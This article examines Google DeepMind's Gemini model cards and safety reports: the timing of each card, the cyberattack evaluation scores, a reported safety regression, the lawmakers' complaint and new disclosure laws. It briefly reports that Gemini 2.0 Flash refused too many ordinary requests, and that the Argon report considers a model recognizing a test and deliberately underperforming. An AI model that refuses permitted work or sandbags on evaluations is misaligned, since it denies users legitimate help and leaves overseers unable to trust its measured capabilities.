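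Google DeepMind had already published one result on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash in March 2025. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave the experimental version 50 hacking exercises from an outside supplier. Each required the model to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated system using at most 30 commands. It solved 11: both trivial exercises, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often made simple syntax errors or kept retrying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

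This result is close to what a reader of the card would want to know, although it isn't a CCL verdict and the version tested wasn't the one Google made generally available. Google later used a benchmark built on the same framework to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro against its cyberattack thresholds. The first public version of that model solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard exercises, though Google may have allowed it more attempts. The card still doesn't mention the paper on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which looks more like carelessness than concealment, since the paper was public and its result was reassuring.

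### When Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse

In May 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's own safety tests, by 4.1% on text and 9.6% on image-to-text, according to *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety*, Briefly's summary of the TechCrunch article. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, on the website AiNews, described a growing tension between following instructions and enforcing policies.

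The figures are correct. Google gives the same ones for the 17 April preview in the June version of the Gemini 2.5 Flash card. The increases over Gemini 2.0 Flash were larger for the generally available version, at 8.7% on text and 12.9% on image-to-text.

Some of the coverage presented the increase as if it were relative. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025) says the new model produces "4.1% more unsafe text", but Google reports an absolute change of 4.1 percentage points. If Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the policies on 5% of the test prompts, that rise would mean 82% more unsafe answers. Google hasn't published the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate the relative increase.

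Google's explanation is that the new model answers requests that older models wrongly refused. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found them overwhelmingly to be either false positives or "not egregious". The genuine failures mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work, such as historical fiction. Google adds that, in its assurance evaluations, the new model's safety was similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

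Decent evidence supports this. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused too much, as Google had admitted in April, and a model can keep its violation rate down by refusing. The Gemini 2.5 Flash preview scored 30.1% higher on following instructions while staying safe. In automated red teaming, it was only slightly worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on dangerous content, at 26.9% against 25.2%.

The explanation fits the later version less well. Between the preview and general availability, the increase in text violations more than doubled, while the gain in instruction following grew only from 30.1% to 33.5%. False positives can explain a difference between two models only if the newer one triggers more of them. That's plausible for a model that answers more borderline requests, but Google hasn't said how many of the flagged answers were false positives.

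Google's documents also give different sizes for the regression. In the technical report, Gemini 2.0 Flash's image-to-text violations are 5.2% above Gemini 1.5 Flash's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's are 6.4% above, a gap of 1.2 points. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash card, updated nine days later, the gap is 12.9 points. Google writes in the card that it had improved its evaluations, so it may have revised the image test in between, but it doesn't explain the difference.

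## Did Google's safety documents arrive on time afterwards?

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was more punctual after that, publishing the cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro no later than the day each model came out as a preview. However, the cards for its smaller models include little about limitations. The laws that require a public safety report would probably still not cover a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash.

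### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories come from both houses of Parliament and from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. TIME reported that they include Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The number of signatories later rose to 63.

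The lawmakers relied on the Seoul commitments, including the promise to disclose any role outsiders play in testing. They also rejected the defence that an experimental release doesn't count, writing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense".

They asked Google DeepMind to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

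The lawmakers' letter complains about Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't mention Gemini 2.0 Flash. But under the definition the lawmakers proposed, the Gemini 2.0 Flash card was 125 days late, compared with 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The spokesperson said its models undergo safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google had declined in April to say whether AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. The spokesperson didn't say when the institute had tested it, so the test may have come too late to inform the March release. The spokesperson also didn't name the other testers, define deployment or offer a timetable. According to a background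 paper by PauseAI, Google had added a mention of "third party external testers" to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 28 April, also without naming them.

### Card dates from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

The dates on Google DeepMind's list of model cards may be revision dates. Even so, if a card's listed date matches the model's release date, the first version appeared that day or earlier, because a revision comes after the original.

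| Model | Release | Card, as listed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 (preview) | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 (preview) | 17 December 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 (preview) | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 (preview) | 3 March 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Exact date not established | 19 May 2026 | Not established |
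| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Exact date not established | 2 September 2026 | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected users) | 13 October 2026 | 13 days at most |
| | 13 October 2026 (everyone) | 13 October 2026 | None |

The preview dates for 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite match those in *Premium museum expansion · Provider catalog*, an unofficial catalogue of AI models. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro has a single entry, "November 2025", for both publication and release. The card may even have been early. An anonymous mirror of it, dated early afternoon on 18 November, Central European time, carries a note that Google had posted the document and withdrawn it, and that the release version was expected within hours.

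The card dates for the two later Flash models are more certain than the release dates. Google's developer conference opened on 19 May 2026, so Google likely published the Gemini 3.5 Flash card on launch day. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card gives its publication month as September. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, found the model in Google's list of cards before 1 a.m. on 3 September, so Google must have published the card on 1 or 2 September.

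The first four rows are a clear improvement on 2025, because all four models came out as previews, the stage at which Google had left Gemini 2.5 Pro undocumented. Google could have claimed again that a preview didn't need a card yet. The letter probably wasn't the main cause. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower mode for hard problems, to paying subscribers on 1 August 2025, four weeks before the letter, and its card has the same date.

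It is harder to say whether the model card for Gemini 4 Argon was on time. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon", but some people outside Google already had it. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was starting with a select group of trusted cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) described them as "a very limited group of testers", with subscribers to Google's most expensive plan to follow. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October and published the card the same day.

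By the lawmakers' definition, that card was on time because the public couldn't use Argon before 13 October. This seems right. A small group of vetted users can ask Google for safety information directly, and a staged release is worthwhile if it lets a company find problems before everyone gets the model. A company could abuse this arrangement only if it expanded the group to thousands of customers without publishing the card.

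Google announced its next large model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, calling it its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and opened it to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google DeepMind's list had no card for Carbon when the newest entry was dated 5 November, so Google again published no card there at the announcement.

### Fuller cards for large models, thin ones for small

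Google published its model cards for large models sooner and also included more in them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a table with a result and a verdict for each of five kinds of severe risk. Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical capability level, but it reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of 12 hard exercises in the older of two test sets, up from 4 for the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of 13 in the newer set.

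Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has a similar table and is more specific in places. On one test of automated AI research, for example, the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Both cards refer readers to a separate report on dangerous capabilities. When the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out, Google had only promised such a report.

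For smaller models, Google often refers readers to another card instead of giving the information itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), the card for a cheap model from July 2026, lists made-up answers ("hallucinations") and occasional slowness as limitations, gives March 2026 as the end of the model's knowledge, and refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for more.

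Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) lists no limitations and only refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card. That card has three sentences on limitations. Two repeat the warnings about hallucinations and slowness, and the third gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which is wrong for the model the reader started with. A reader who opens all three documents therefore learns nothing about that model's limitations beyond what is in the first.

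The references on risks are more useful, but following them also takes the reader through three cards. The Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite card refers to the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refers to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. There, Google names two main risks: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and behaviour that may get worse over a long conversation. Google wrote this about a much larger model, eight months before it released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

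There's a reasonable case for cross-references when models share training data or hardware, since Google doesn't have to repeat the same paragraph in every card. The case is weaker for limitations and risks, which can change with each round of training and with the size of the model. The chain of references also gets longer as Google adds models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) each name the previous Flash model as the base, which puts Gemini 3.8 Flash five steps from Gemini 3 Pro.

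Google does test the small models themselves against its content policies, and it publishes the results in their model cards. The cards still give only the change from an older model, but some changes are now large enough to set a minimum for the older model's violation rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate on prompts with images was 21.7 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, so the automated test must have found that the older model broke the policies on at least 21.7% of those prompts. Likewise, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on text must have been at least 10.4%, because Gemini 3 Pro's was 10.4 points lower.

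These rates come from Google's own test prompts, not ordinary use. Still, it's odd that readers have to work out a minimum from the next model's card when Google could publish the actual figure.

The newer small-model cards improve on the Gemini 2.0 Flash card, which had no verdict on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on the results for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, much as Google had relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card needs a slightly different argument because that model "excels at agents and coding" and is newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google had fully tested. In that card, Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities in the areas of severe risk. Google also says the model stayed below the critical level in extra cyberattack tests, but it gives no scores.

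### The Gemini 4 Argon report

On 13 October 2026, two hours after the post that opened Argon to the public, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The main document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is more than 90 pages long, while the Gemini 2.0 Flash card is six.

The report covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for manipulating people. It also discusses at length loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For weapons, Google considers whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which would make the other results unreliable. On automated AI research, Google finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI is taking over some components of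 the work.

Outside testing has a general section near the start and its own section under each of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, all about a page long. When Gemini 3 came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had complained that the outside testers were anonymous. He argued that known institutions could confirm Google's basic account on release day, even if their full reports took longer. A page is enough to name the testers and give the dates of their tests, the two things the lawmakers had asked for.

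Argon is comparable to the models for which OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards, so its report mainly shows that Google now documents its largest models at a similar length. The Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite card is the kind of document that compares more closely with the Gemini 2.0 Flash card.

### What the law now requires

Google's 2023 and 2024 promises set no deadline for reports on individual models, but California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that do.

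| Rules | Start | When the report is due | Is it public? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Before or at deployment | Yes | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Before or at deployment | Yes | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | By the time the model goes on the market | Partly | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |

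Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a model card. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to SB 53.

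SB 53 also partly settles the old argument over experimental releases. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could try to use this exception for experimental versions, but it would struggle to do so for one that every user of its chatbot could select, like the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The limited release of Argon is less clear. The report was due on 13 October if the cyber defenders were mainly testing the model for Google, but on 30 September if they were mainly using it to protect their own systems.

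The European code is voluntary, but Google signed it in 2025, and the AI Act behind it is binding. Signatories send their full report to the EU's AI Office, and can take up to 15 more working days if they send an interim version on time. They have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore meet the European deadline without publishing anything.

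Google hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train Gemini 2.0 Flash. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) active for each piece of text, and by the number of pieces in the training data. With 15 trillion pieces, a plausible amount for a model of that period, training would cross the European threshold at about 110 billion active parameters and the American ones at about 1.1 trillion. A fast, cheap model is very unlikely to have a trillion active parameters. It might have 110 billion, though that also seems high. A model like Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore almost certainly falls outside the two American laws and probably falls outside the European rules on systemic risk.

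Some newer small models could fall under SB 53 because California counts the computation used for the original training run together with that used for any later modifications to the same model. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, which could mean that Google modified Gemini 3 Pro directly or that it trained a separate small model on the larger one's answers, a common technique called distillation. The computation used for Gemini 3 Pro would count too in the first case, but it is much less clear that it would in the second.

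The EU also places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. They must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, and to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish safety results. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash before these duties began, so it would have had until August 2027 to meet them, but it shut the model down in June 2026.
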